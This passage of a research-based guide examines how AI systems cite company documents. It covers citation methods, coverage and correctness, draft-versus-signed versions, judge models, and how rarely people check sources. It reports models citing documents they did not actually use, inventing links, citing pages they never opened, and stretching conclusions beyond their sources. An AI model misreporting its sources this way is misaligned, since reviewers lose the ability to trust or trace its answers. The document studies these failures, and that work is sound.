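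The Next Web notes that letting Copilot index less content would limit what a future flaw could reach. Hiding a site from Copilot has a similar benefit, but someone who steals Priya's password could still open the site directly. Correcting the site's permission list protects against both a Copilot flaw and a stolen password.

The 20-fold reduction applies to one account, and an attacker can send the same email to many people. The EchoLeak record includes an assessment that the attack could be automated. If 20 employees could each reach a different 5,000 files, an attack that worked on all of them would expose 100,000 files again. Colleagues' files overlap, so the total would probably be lower, but it could still be far more than 5,000.

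Some accounts remain valuable to an attacker however carefully the company sets permissions. The head of legal, for example, needs the contract, the private emails about the fee, and the papers from every other dispute and negotiation. The company can remove access to files the job doesn't require, or keep the assistant out of the head of legal's mailbox and accept less complete answers.

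## How an answer gets its citations

Permissions can't keep the old draft out of Priya's answer, but a citation to document C could help her notice the mistake. How much she can learn from a citation depends on how the software produced it.

### The model writes source numbers

In the simplest method, software numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to cite them as it writes. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical instruction, which requires a citation for every factual claim and at least one in each sentence. If the passage from document A is number 1 and the passage from C is number 2, the model might write that the fee is £200,000 and put a 1 after the sentence. The software then turns the 1 into a link.

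The model predicts a citation number the same way it predicts the words around it, so it can cite passage 2 when it should cite passage 1, or cite passage 7 when it received only five. Software can easily catch the second error, but catching the first requires comparing the claim with the cited passage. This method works with almost any model and needs no extra step, but it does little to guarantee that citations are correct.

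### The system records the exact passage

Anthropic's *Citations* is a feature for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Software splits each document into sentences before the model reads it. As the model answers, it marks which sentences support each part of the answer. The software then returns the text of those sentences with a page number for a PDF or a character position for plain text.

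This largely rules out invented quotations. Anthropic's documentation once guaranteed that every citation would point to a real place in the documents provided, but Anthropic has since removed that sentence. When it launched the feature, Anthropic (2025) quoted a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that its rate of invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%. The feature does not guarantee a citation for every claim, and Anthropic warns developers that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

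An exact quotation shows that the words are in the source, but they may not support the conclusion. Suppose the signed contract says, "The customer may leave early on payment of £200,000", and the next sentence limits this right to the period after the first two years. The assistant could quote the first sentence accurately and still wrongly tell Priya that her company can leave tomorrow. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that about 4% to 6% of the verbatim extracts it checked from two research agents were accurate but unclear or misleading without the surrounding text.

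### Finding sources for a finished answer

Software can also let the model finish its answer and then search for a passage to match each sentence. It may compare the wording, or use an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. According to Qian and colleagues, comparing wording takes little computation, but it is hard to decide how similar two texts must be. Entailment models are more accurate but struggle when a claim needs several sources. For example, if the assistant tells the head of legal that the exit fee has fallen by £80,000, the claim needs both document A, which gives £200,000, and document B, which gives £120,000.

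*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using one small model. On a set of short factual claims, citing during writing scored 94% for accuracy but included only 27% of the expected sources. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% and included 74%. The paper calls this trade-off consistent, but on a set of questions with longer answers, the best method for adding citations afterwards did better on both measures.

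A search for supporting text can also find support for a mistake. If the finished answer gives the fee as £250,000, document C will match it closely. The resulting link shows Priya that a document supports the answer, but not where the model got the figure.

### Checking each claim and revising the answer

VeriCite, the system that Qian and colleagues built, adds checks before the final answer:

1. The model drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment model tests each statement against the passages it cites. The software discards any statement that fails.
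2. The model reads each retrieved passage separately and, if the passage seems useful, writes down what it contributes to the answer. The entailment model tests these notes too, and the software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into a readable answer, removes repetition and merges the citations.

In one test with a small model, Llama 3 8B, removing the entailment checks lowered the citation F1 score from 77.7 to 68.9 but barely changed the accuracy of the answers. F1 here combines how well the citations support the statements with how relevant each citation is. On 200 questions, the score was 73.0 when Llama checked its own statements and 80.1 when the specialised entailment model checked them.

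VeriCite does not check the answer again after the final rewrite, so the model could still change a claim's meaning when it merges two sentences. A company could add that check, but even a perfect entailment check would approve the £250,000 fee with a citation to document C, because the draft states that figure.

### Coverage and correctness

Citation coverage is the share of factual claims in an answer that have a citation. Citation correctness is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports:

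coverage = cited claims ÷ all factual claims

correctness = cited claims that the source supports ÷ cited claims

Suppose Priya receives an answer with five claims.

| Claim | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The early-exit fee is £200,000 | A | Yes |
| The company must give 90 days' notice | A | Yes |
| The notice must be in writing | A | Yes |
| The supplier will refund prepaid orders | A | No, it only promises to discuss a refund |
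| The final invoice is due within 30 days | None | No source to check |

Four of the five claims have citations, and the contract supports three of those four:

coverage = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

correctness = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

Multiplying the two gives the share of all claims that have a supporting citation:

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

A company needs both figures because an assistant can improve one at the expense of the other. If the assistant removed the citation from the refund claim, correctness would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to 60%, but the claim would still be wrong. Neither figure measures whether a claim is true. The fee claim counts as correct because document A supports it, even though the current fee is £120,000.

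The results also depend on which sentences count as factual claims. Counting every sentence would make coverage look worse than it is, because some sentences don't need a source. "You asked about leaving the contract" doesn't need one, and a total that the assistant calculated from figures it has already cited may not need one. For *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people classify the statements in 1,200 AI answers. About 87% drew on the retrieved passages, and most of the rest followed from something earlier in the answer.

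A yes-or-no test of support also doesn't check whether the assistant could have cited a better source. Xu and colleagues describe an answer that cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia when a physics book would be more credible. Similarly, if documents A and C both require 90 days' notice, a citation to the draft would count as correct, but Priya should rely on the signed contract. Xu and colleagues' automatic measure takes into account all the passages the assistant retrieved. Its scores correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure they tested.

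### The source that supports a claim and the source the model used

A document can support a claim that the model took from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and influenced the model to write it. In their example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer without using the retrieved pages, then cite one that supports it. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as if the model had used the page. Citations that software adds to a finished answer are, in their words, "unfaithful to the model by design".

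One test for post-rationalization is to copy a few words from a model's answer into a document that the model did not cite, then ask the question again. Command R+ cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and added a control without the copied words. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

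Khan and Bhuyan's basic model followed the copied words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57% because the models and counting rules differed. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model trained by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly more faithful, though the study could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test is indirect, because adding words to a document might also change how the model arrives at its answer.

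van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model instead. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other to see which parts affected the citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. It could also operate separately from the process that produced the answer. When they amplified the parts involved, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers. If larger models use the same shortcut, it would not help them choose between Priya's signed contract and the draft, since both name the supplier.

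When Priya is checking a fact, it matters less whether the model used document A or guessed correctly. She can open A and read the clause to see whether the signed contract sets a fee of £200,000.

It matters much more when someone is trying to trace an error. Suppose the assistant gives the fee as £250,000 and cites a budget spreadsheet whose author copied the figure from the draft. Priya's colleagues correct the spreadsheet, but the next day the assistant gives the same answer, because the model had taken the figure from document C.

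Asking the model which document it used may not help. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compares models' own accounts with the effect of removing each document, and finds the accounts unreliable. Removing documents is a more direct way to trace an error. The effect of a document d on an answer is:

effect(d) = |P(answer with all documents) − P(answer without d)|

Here P is the probability that the model gives that answer. If the model says £250,000 in 90% of attempts with every document available, but only 5% without document C, the effect of C is 0.85. The test can miss a source when two documents contain the same error, because the model can still get the figure from the other, so someone would have to remove both.

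Tracing is harder when several agents pass notes to one another. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through research agents that write long reports from the web. An agent might invent a claim, rely on a note that had no citation, write an uncited sentence, or cite only some of the sources it needed. In one system, the main agent, which assembled the final reports, introduced 84.7% of the errors in those reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited information and giving it source extracts instead of other agents' notes raised the share of fully supported claims by 5%.

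### Drafts and superseded versions

Internal documents often contradict each other because they date from different stages of the same work, and an ordinary search can handle this badly. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. That version did not have the setting, so pages about later versions matched the question better, and the search ranked the correct page last of seven.

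Restricting the search to the right version and organising the index by version together raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. A simple filter on recorded version details worked about as well as a more elaborate map of how the versions were related. But the tests used software documentation and UK legislation, which have unusually clear version records. A company's folder might contain "contract final", "contract final 2" and "contract final signed". The date of the last change doesn't reliably show which version is right, because someone may have saved a draft again after the company signed the contract.

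File formats can also make the wrong version easier to cite. Companies often keep signed contracts as scans, and Anthropic's feature can't cite a scan that contains no extractable text. If document A, the contract, is a scan and document C, the draft, is a text file, the assistant could cite the draft exactly but not the contract.

### Email threads, spreadsheets and moved files

A long email thread may include proposals nobody accepted. *WinSyn* (2026), which describes a way to generate realistic company emails for testing, points out that rejected options and abandoned threads remain in the record, while some relevant context exists only in people's heads. Suppose the finance director first suggests a fee of £150,000 in document B, and the two executives settle on £120,000 nine messages later. If the head of legal asks about the fee, the assistant could quote the first message exactly and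 still give the wrong fee. Email programs also copy old messages below new replies, so a citation can give an old proposal the date of a newer reply.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such corrections in simulated workplaces. Staff corrected figures in chat or in revised files, while the old versions stayed in the collection. When sources disagreed, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 36.3% of questions correctly with ten retrieved records and 55.2% with fifty. This was partly a retrieval problem, as a search for ten records found only about 41% of the evidence needed across all questions. In one case, someone had moved a deadline from 1 to 2 September. The model gave the new deadline correctly, but gave it again when asked for the previous one. A citation to either message would have led to a real deadline, so the reader would also have needed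 to know when that deadline applied.

A spreadsheet usually shows only its current values. If the assistant cites a cell that contains £1.2 million on Monday and someone updates the cell on Wednesday, a reader who checks the citation later may think the assistant misread it. The citation needs to include the value and the time the assistant read it, or link to a copy saved at that time.

A simpler problem is that a link based on a folder's location may stop working when someone reorganises the folder. A permanent document number avoids this if the file store provides one. The document numbers in Anthropic's citations show only a document's position in the material sent with a request, so the company's software has to match that position to the original file.

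### Documents written by an assistant

Assistants can also create sources. Suppose a colleague asks for a briefing on supplier costs, and the assistant takes the £250,000 fee from the old draft. The colleague saves the briefing to a shared drive, and the overnight update adds it to the index. When Priya asks about the fee, the assistant can cite both the draft and the briefing. She appears to have two sources that agree, but the briefing only repeats the draft.

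Models may even favour text they wrote themselves. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) turned a model's answers into articles and used them as sources when they asked the model the same question again. The model cited its own articles more often than their share of the sources would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality. In one experiment with questions about products, people and places, the model initially named exactly the same set of items every time for about 3% of questions. This rose to 22.8% after the researchers replaced one source with the model's own article. The effect may be weaker for a question about a contract fee, because these were public web questions and many had no single correct answer.

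A company could check assistant-written documents before adding them to the index. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) proposes testing whether the sources support the text, whether it cites them properly, and whether it adds anything new. In the paper's experiments, these checks reduced the number of added documents from 500 to 140. They could still admit the briefing about supplier costs, because document C supports its figure. Labeling the briefing as assistant-written and linking to the original source would at least show Priya that it is not independent evidence.

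### What a citation should record

A useful citation gives Priya enough information to judge the document as well as find it. For the old draft, it might contain the following.

| Detail | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The fee clause on page 14, quoted in full | Shows which words supposedly support the claim |
| Version | Draft 3 | Distinguishes it from similar files |
| Date | Written 4 March, read by the assistant 9 June | Shows its age and whether it could have changed since |
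| Author | A lawyer in the legal department | Shows whom to ask and that a person wrote it |
| Status | Obsolete, replaced by document A | Warns her not to rely on the fee |

Anthropic's citations include the passage, its location and the document's title, but have no separate fields for version, date, author or status. Developers can give the model these details as background, but the model can't cite them. The company using the model would have to add them to the citation with its own software. File stores usually record dates and the names of people who edited a file, so the software could add much of this automatically.

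Status is harder, because somebody has to know that one document replaced another. A document's status can also change when the file does not. Document A has not changed since the company signed it, but the later emails reduced its exit fee. If the head of legal changed its status from "signed" to "signed, later amended", Priya would know to ask about the fee before relying on the £200,000 figure.

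## How often the cited sources support the answer

Most research on citation quality uses the public web because companies rarely let outsiders study their internal documents. But a few researchers have tested assistants on their own companies' files, and their results are probably the best guide to how Priya's assistant would do.

### Citations in company documents

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SmartSearch, which uses the internal wiki of the Russian technology company T-Tech. Experts wrote the questions and identified one wiki page that was enough to answer each. The agent could search the wiki for passages or ask a second copy of the model that could read the whole page.

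The test has two main scores. Recall is the share of expected facts that appear in the agent's answer, with half credit for a partial match. The grounded rate is the share of the answer's claims with a supporting citation, calculated as citation coverage multiplied by citation correctness. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, had a grounded rate of 85% and a recall of 55%. The other five had grounded rates of 75% to 78% and recall of 32% to 43%.

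Even the best agent therefore left out nearly half of what it should have reported. If Priya's assistant gave the exit fee with a correct citation but omitted the 90 days' notice, its grounded rate would still be 100%.

A grounded rate of 85% also means that 15 claims in 100 have a missing or faulty citation. Tsymboi and colleagues do not report coverage and correctness separately, and very different assistants could get the same score:

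1.00 × 0.85 = 0.85 × 1.00 = 0.85

The first assistant cites a source for every claim but is wrong 15% of the time. The second leaves 15% of its claims uncited but makes no mistakes in the rest. Priya would find the second much easier to work with because she can see a missing citation without opening a document.

Small error rates per claim also add up over a whole answer. If each claim independently had an 85% chance of support, an answer with five claims would be fully supported less than half the time:

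0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

If 75% of statements are supported, the share of faultless answers falls to 24%. Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, so the real share may be higher. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50% to 90% of whole responses from seven models were not fully supported.

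SmartSearch is easier than much office work because the experts excluded questions that needed information from more than one page. They would have excluded Priya's question about the current fee, which depends on both a contract and a later email thread.

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models on about 500 questions from a month-long trial with 55 users of an assistant at Bloomberg, the financial information company. With an ordinary instruction to cite sources, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's contained a link to a page the search had not returned. An instruction to cite a source after every sentence raised these rates to 54% and 23%. The models may have invented links when they had no suitable source. If so, a company that requires a citation for every sentence could make its citations worse.

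Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant passages first. Software then compares each passage with the page it supposedly came from:

overlap = five-word sequences found in both ÷ all five-word sequences in the passage

The software keeps a passage if the overlap is above 0.7, and keeps only the matching part if the overlap is lower but not zero. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved pages and either corrects the link or discards the passage. The model then writes its answer from what remains.

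This eliminated the invented links. The share of answers that cited at least one page chosen by an expert also rose, from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger. This measure is lenient because an answer with one good citation and four bad ones would pass.

*DRBench* (2025) uses invented companies instead. It contains 100 research tasks, each typically with 3 to 16 supporting files spread across applications such as email, chat and cloud storage. The agent also has to search the public web. The benchmark's "factuality" score measures whether the cited sources support the agent's findings. A finding fails if it has no citation or cites a source that doesn't exist. For the other findings, software selects the five most relevant passages from the cited document, and a judge model decides whether they support the finding.

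The benchmark's own agent, running on GPT-5, scored 72% when it had to find the files in the applications and 76% when it received them directly. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 84% when it received the files directly. A more elaborate planning step lowered the GPT-5 agent's score in the applications from 72% to 62%. As in SmartSearch, the agents omitted many facts, and even Deep Research reported only 42% of those it should have found.

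### Tests that score only the answer

Some larger tests of company search don't measure citations. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional technology company and wrote 500 questions about them. They removed citations before scoring so that reference formatting wouldn't influence the judge.

GPT-5.4 answered 69% of the questions correctly with keyword search results and 51% with results from a vector search like the one described earlier. An agent that explored the files itself got 61%. Keyword search found 68% of the necessary documents, while vector search found only 46%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models behind vector search are trained mostly on public text, which contains little of the jargon and project names that companies use.

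None of these figures measures how often a citation was wrong. An assistant could give Priya the right fee but link to the wrong file.

Lee and colleagues also score only answers, using simulated workplace records that contain corrections and old versions. GPT-5.6 Sol got 53% of their questions right with ten retrieved records and 68% with fifty. When the records did not contain the answer, it recognised this 66% of the time with ten records and 72% with fifty. All three systems in EnterpriseRAG-Bench recognised all 20 of its unanswerable questions. Lee and colleagues made some of theirs by changing one detail of an answerable question, so the records still contained something close to an answer. An assistant that answers an unanswerable question has no correct source to cite.

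The scores from these five tests look similar, but they measure different things.

| Test | Documents | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartSearch | Real company wiki | Claims with a supporting citation | 75–85% |
| EvidenT, ordinary instruction | Real Bloomberg documents | Answers citing at least one expert-chosen page | 52–73% |
| DRBench, GPT-5 systems | Invented company files and the web | Findings with a supporting citation | 62–84% |
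| EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Invented company files | Correct answers | 51–69% |
| MMEnterprise-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated workplace records | Correct answers | 53–68% |

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

The web studies are larger and cover more of the well-known models. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then split the report into sentences, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages.

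The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. They used a judge model for the last two checks. In the factual check, a claim passed if the page supported it or was consistent with it. It failed if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge model's result was uncertain, so a failed claim may still be true.

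For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and 94% of pages were relevant, yet the pages supported only 48% of claims. A reader who checks only that a link opens a relevant page therefore learns very little about whether the claim is sound.

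Some of the failures come from the scoring rules, which penalise missing citations as well as wrong ones. If a passage has one citation at the end, the software checks all the uncited sentences before it against that source. Suppose Priya's assistant writes three sentences, saying that notice periods vary between suppliers, that this contract requires 90 days, and that the notice must be in writing, and cites the contract only after the third. The first sentence would fail because the contract doesn't cover other suppliers, although the citation may not have been intended for that sentence.

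For the relevance check, the judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues do not state whether the same limit applied to the factual check. If it did, a clause on page 14 of a contract would have counted as absent.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the citation is in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims against every source cited in an answer as well as the nearest one. When a cited source supported a claim, it was usually the nearest one, but for a substantial share of claims it was a different source in the same answer. Other claims matched pages that the assistant had found but not cited. Onweller and colleagues' method would count such claims as failures, and a busy reviewer might too.

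### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also changed the maximum number of tool calls, which are steps such as running a search or opening a page. The table shows the share of claims that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
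| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links worked and the pages were relevant at every depth. The researchers blame information overload for the citation errors. A model that has read many pages has more facts to keep apart and more chances to attach one to the wrong source.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent with more searches may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth, and an agent limited to two calls can't have had many pages to cite, so the high starting figures may rest on a small sample. For GPT-5.4, most of the decline came in the first and last steps, and support fell by only nine percentage points between 10 and 100 calls.

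The AgenticRAG tests, in which repeated searching made answers far more accurate, scored answers to specific questions, while Onweller and colleagues scored every cited sentence in a report. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. An agent could find Priya's exit fee on its twentieth search and still cite the wrong source for half of the explanation around it. One option, which Onweller and colleagues did not test, would be to let the agent search widely but write its answer from a few documents that it selects at the end.

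### Conclusions that go further than their sources

An answer can mislead even if each of its citations passes a check. Suppose Priya asks an agent whether her company should change suppliers. The agent finds a quote from a rival supplier that is 10% below the current price, and an email from a sister company that changed suppliers in six weeks. It concludes that switching "will cut costs by 10% within two months" and cites both documents.

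A checker that compares each half of the sentence with its source will find the 10% in the quote and the six weeks in the email. But the quote applies only to orders above 50,000 units, and the sister company already had an account with its new supplier. The signed contract, which the agent cites elsewhere in the same answer, adds an exit fee. To see that the conclusion is too strong, the checker would have to read all three documents and look for reasons to doubt it.

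Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report concluded that using three techniques together would let an AI model grow very large without becoming much slower. The sources showed that each technique could save computation in some settings, but none had tested all three together.

The test for smoothing starts with a model extracting a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. For each conclusion, one agent searches every document the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches the same documents for exceptions, limits and contrary results. Software then groups the evidence from all the documents by topic, such as price. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 1 means no smoothing, 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or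 more means severe smoothing. A 5 can also mean that the sources don't support the conclusion at all.

The study tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. Each question required the system to weigh several sources. The ranges below run from each system's best dataset to its worst.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
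| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports on every dataset. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system, the number of citations made almost no difference. The researchers noticed more smoothing when a question asked for a comparison. A question like "Which of these suppliers is better?" implies that one is better, and the agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice.

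The agents often cited pages they had not opened. In one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the short extracts in the search results, which for Luna had a median length of 585 characters, so they would have missed an exception further down the page.

The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and new instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. With the documents but no new instructions, Sonnet's share was still about 51%.

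### When a model is the judge

In most of these studies, a language model decides whether a source supports a claim, and it makes mistakes. Tsymboi and colleagues found 92% agreement between their citation judges and people. If the remaining 8% were all errors in the same direction, a measured grounded rate of 85% could correspond to a true rate of about 77% or 93%.

Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not name the model or report how often it agreed with people. In DRBench, human reviewers agreed with the judge's recall decisions 91% of the time, but they did not check its citation decisions.

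Judging whether a conclusion is too strong is harder still. Two people who scored 73 conclusions for Singha Roy and colleagues gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with one of them about as closely, but that person agreed on only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more. The exact percentages in the table above are therefore uncertain, though the gap between Gemini and the GPT-5.6 models is probably too large for such disagreements to explain. Onweller and colleagues also warn that judge models can favour output like their own, and GPT-5 comes from the same company as the two systems with the best results.

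A more expensive judge may not solve the problem. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judge models on a deliberately difficult set of claims, of which the sources supported only 18.4%. The models' F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error.

Suppose a judge had a precision and recall of 75% each, which gives an F1 of 0.75, and checked 1,000 citations from that set. Of the 184 good citations it would approve 138, and it would also approve 46 bad ones:

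138 + 46 = 184

The total is exactly right, although a quarter of the approvals are wrong. Such a judge could give a company a fair estimate of its assistant's overall error rate, but Priya should not rely on it to approve a particular claim about the exit fee.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) finds that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on which model checks them, and argues that a single figure can't be compared across studies. T-Tech's 85% and the 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 come from different judges, scoring rules and kinds of question, so they don't show that assistants cite company documents better than web pages.

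### How far the web results apply to company files

Onweller and colleagues say their study did not cover assistants that cite internal documents. Some of the problems they measured should be milder inside a company. Priya's assistant won't run into paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, and a question about one fee needs far fewer citations than a long research report.

In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given documents to use in answering scientific questions. Their answers were highly relevant but drew mostly on the models' training, and scored poorly for faithfulness to the documents. This reliance on training should also be less of a problem with unpublished facts such as Priya's exit fee.

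Company files are harder in other respects. Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each document and its ten nearest neighbours. It was 0.83 for a sample of real documents from their own company, Onyx, and 0.69 for a collection of web pages. When documents are so alike, an assistant can more easily cite the wrong one, as with Priya's contract and the old draft. Checking whether the source is relevant would also catch fewer mistakes, since almost any file about the supplier would pass.

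Smoothing probably also occurs when staff ask for a judgement instead of a fact. An assistant that retrieves short passages from company documents has the same limitation as an agent that reads only search extracts.

Newer models are not reliably better at citing sources that support their claims. In the PwC tests, the share of supported claims fell from 77% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% with Opus 4.6, and from 59% with GPT-5.2 to 48% with GPT-5.4. The most recent models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Only the smoothing study measured how well those three models' sources supported their claims, and it tested them on web research.

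A company that wants a figure for its own assistant could have someone check a random sample of claims against their sources. Kabra and colleagues use a standard formula for the margin of error, where p is the measured share and n is the size of the sample:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the sources supported 160 of 200 claims, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. The margin would be wider if many of the claims came from the same few answers, because errors within an answer tend to occur together.

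## How well reviewers catch errors with citations

An assistant that sometimes cites the wrong source can still be safe to use if someone notices the mistakes. To catch one, Priya has to open the cited document, find the relevant passage and recognise that it doesn't support the claim. In a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 630 respondents (63.6%) treated reading and verifying work done with AI as the minimum a person owes colleagues before sharing it. The survey asked what people should do, but researchers who track what people actually do find much less checking.

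### How often people look at the sources

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Participants asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. About half of those who saw citations got links to relevant web pages, and the rest got random links from earlier participants' questions.

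Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, the researchers found that having citations added 0.394 points and that making them random took away 0.268:

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. But that gain is small and could be due to chance, because each of the two figures has a standard error of about 0.09. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is much stronger.

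Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Even this figure may overstate checking, because the software counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number to display the web address, even if they never opened the page. Participants who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already doubted it. Those who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less afterwards. Ding and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, so the experiment measured trust and checking but not how many errors people caught.

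People check even less in everyday web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. An employee who has to defend a figure to a manager has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, so neither rate applies directly to Priya's office.

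Citations can make an assistant more popular without making its users more careful. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI systems that search the web, found that users favoured answers with more references. A vendor that relies on user ratings to improve its product may have an incentive to add citations that few people will read.

### What people do with the evidence

Opening a source helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with links to sources, an explanation, both or neither.

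| What came with the wrong answer | People who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% |

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Sources alone reduced it by ten percentage points, but most of that benefit disappeared when the answer also had a fluent explanation. Workplace assistants usually provide both sources and explanations.

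Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Most of those who clicked still got it wrong, although the sources were generally accurate. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, which probably made the AI's mistakes unusually believable.

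Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared ways of presenting evidence by asking 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The researchers replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the evidence, so the results describe people who did look at it.

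The explanation was the fastest to use, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with the explanation accepted far more answers. That combination hides a large difference in how many errors they caught, which can be worked out from the averages. Let c be the share of wrong answers that people caught, and r the share of right answers that they accepted:

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3c

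acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r and gives:

c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

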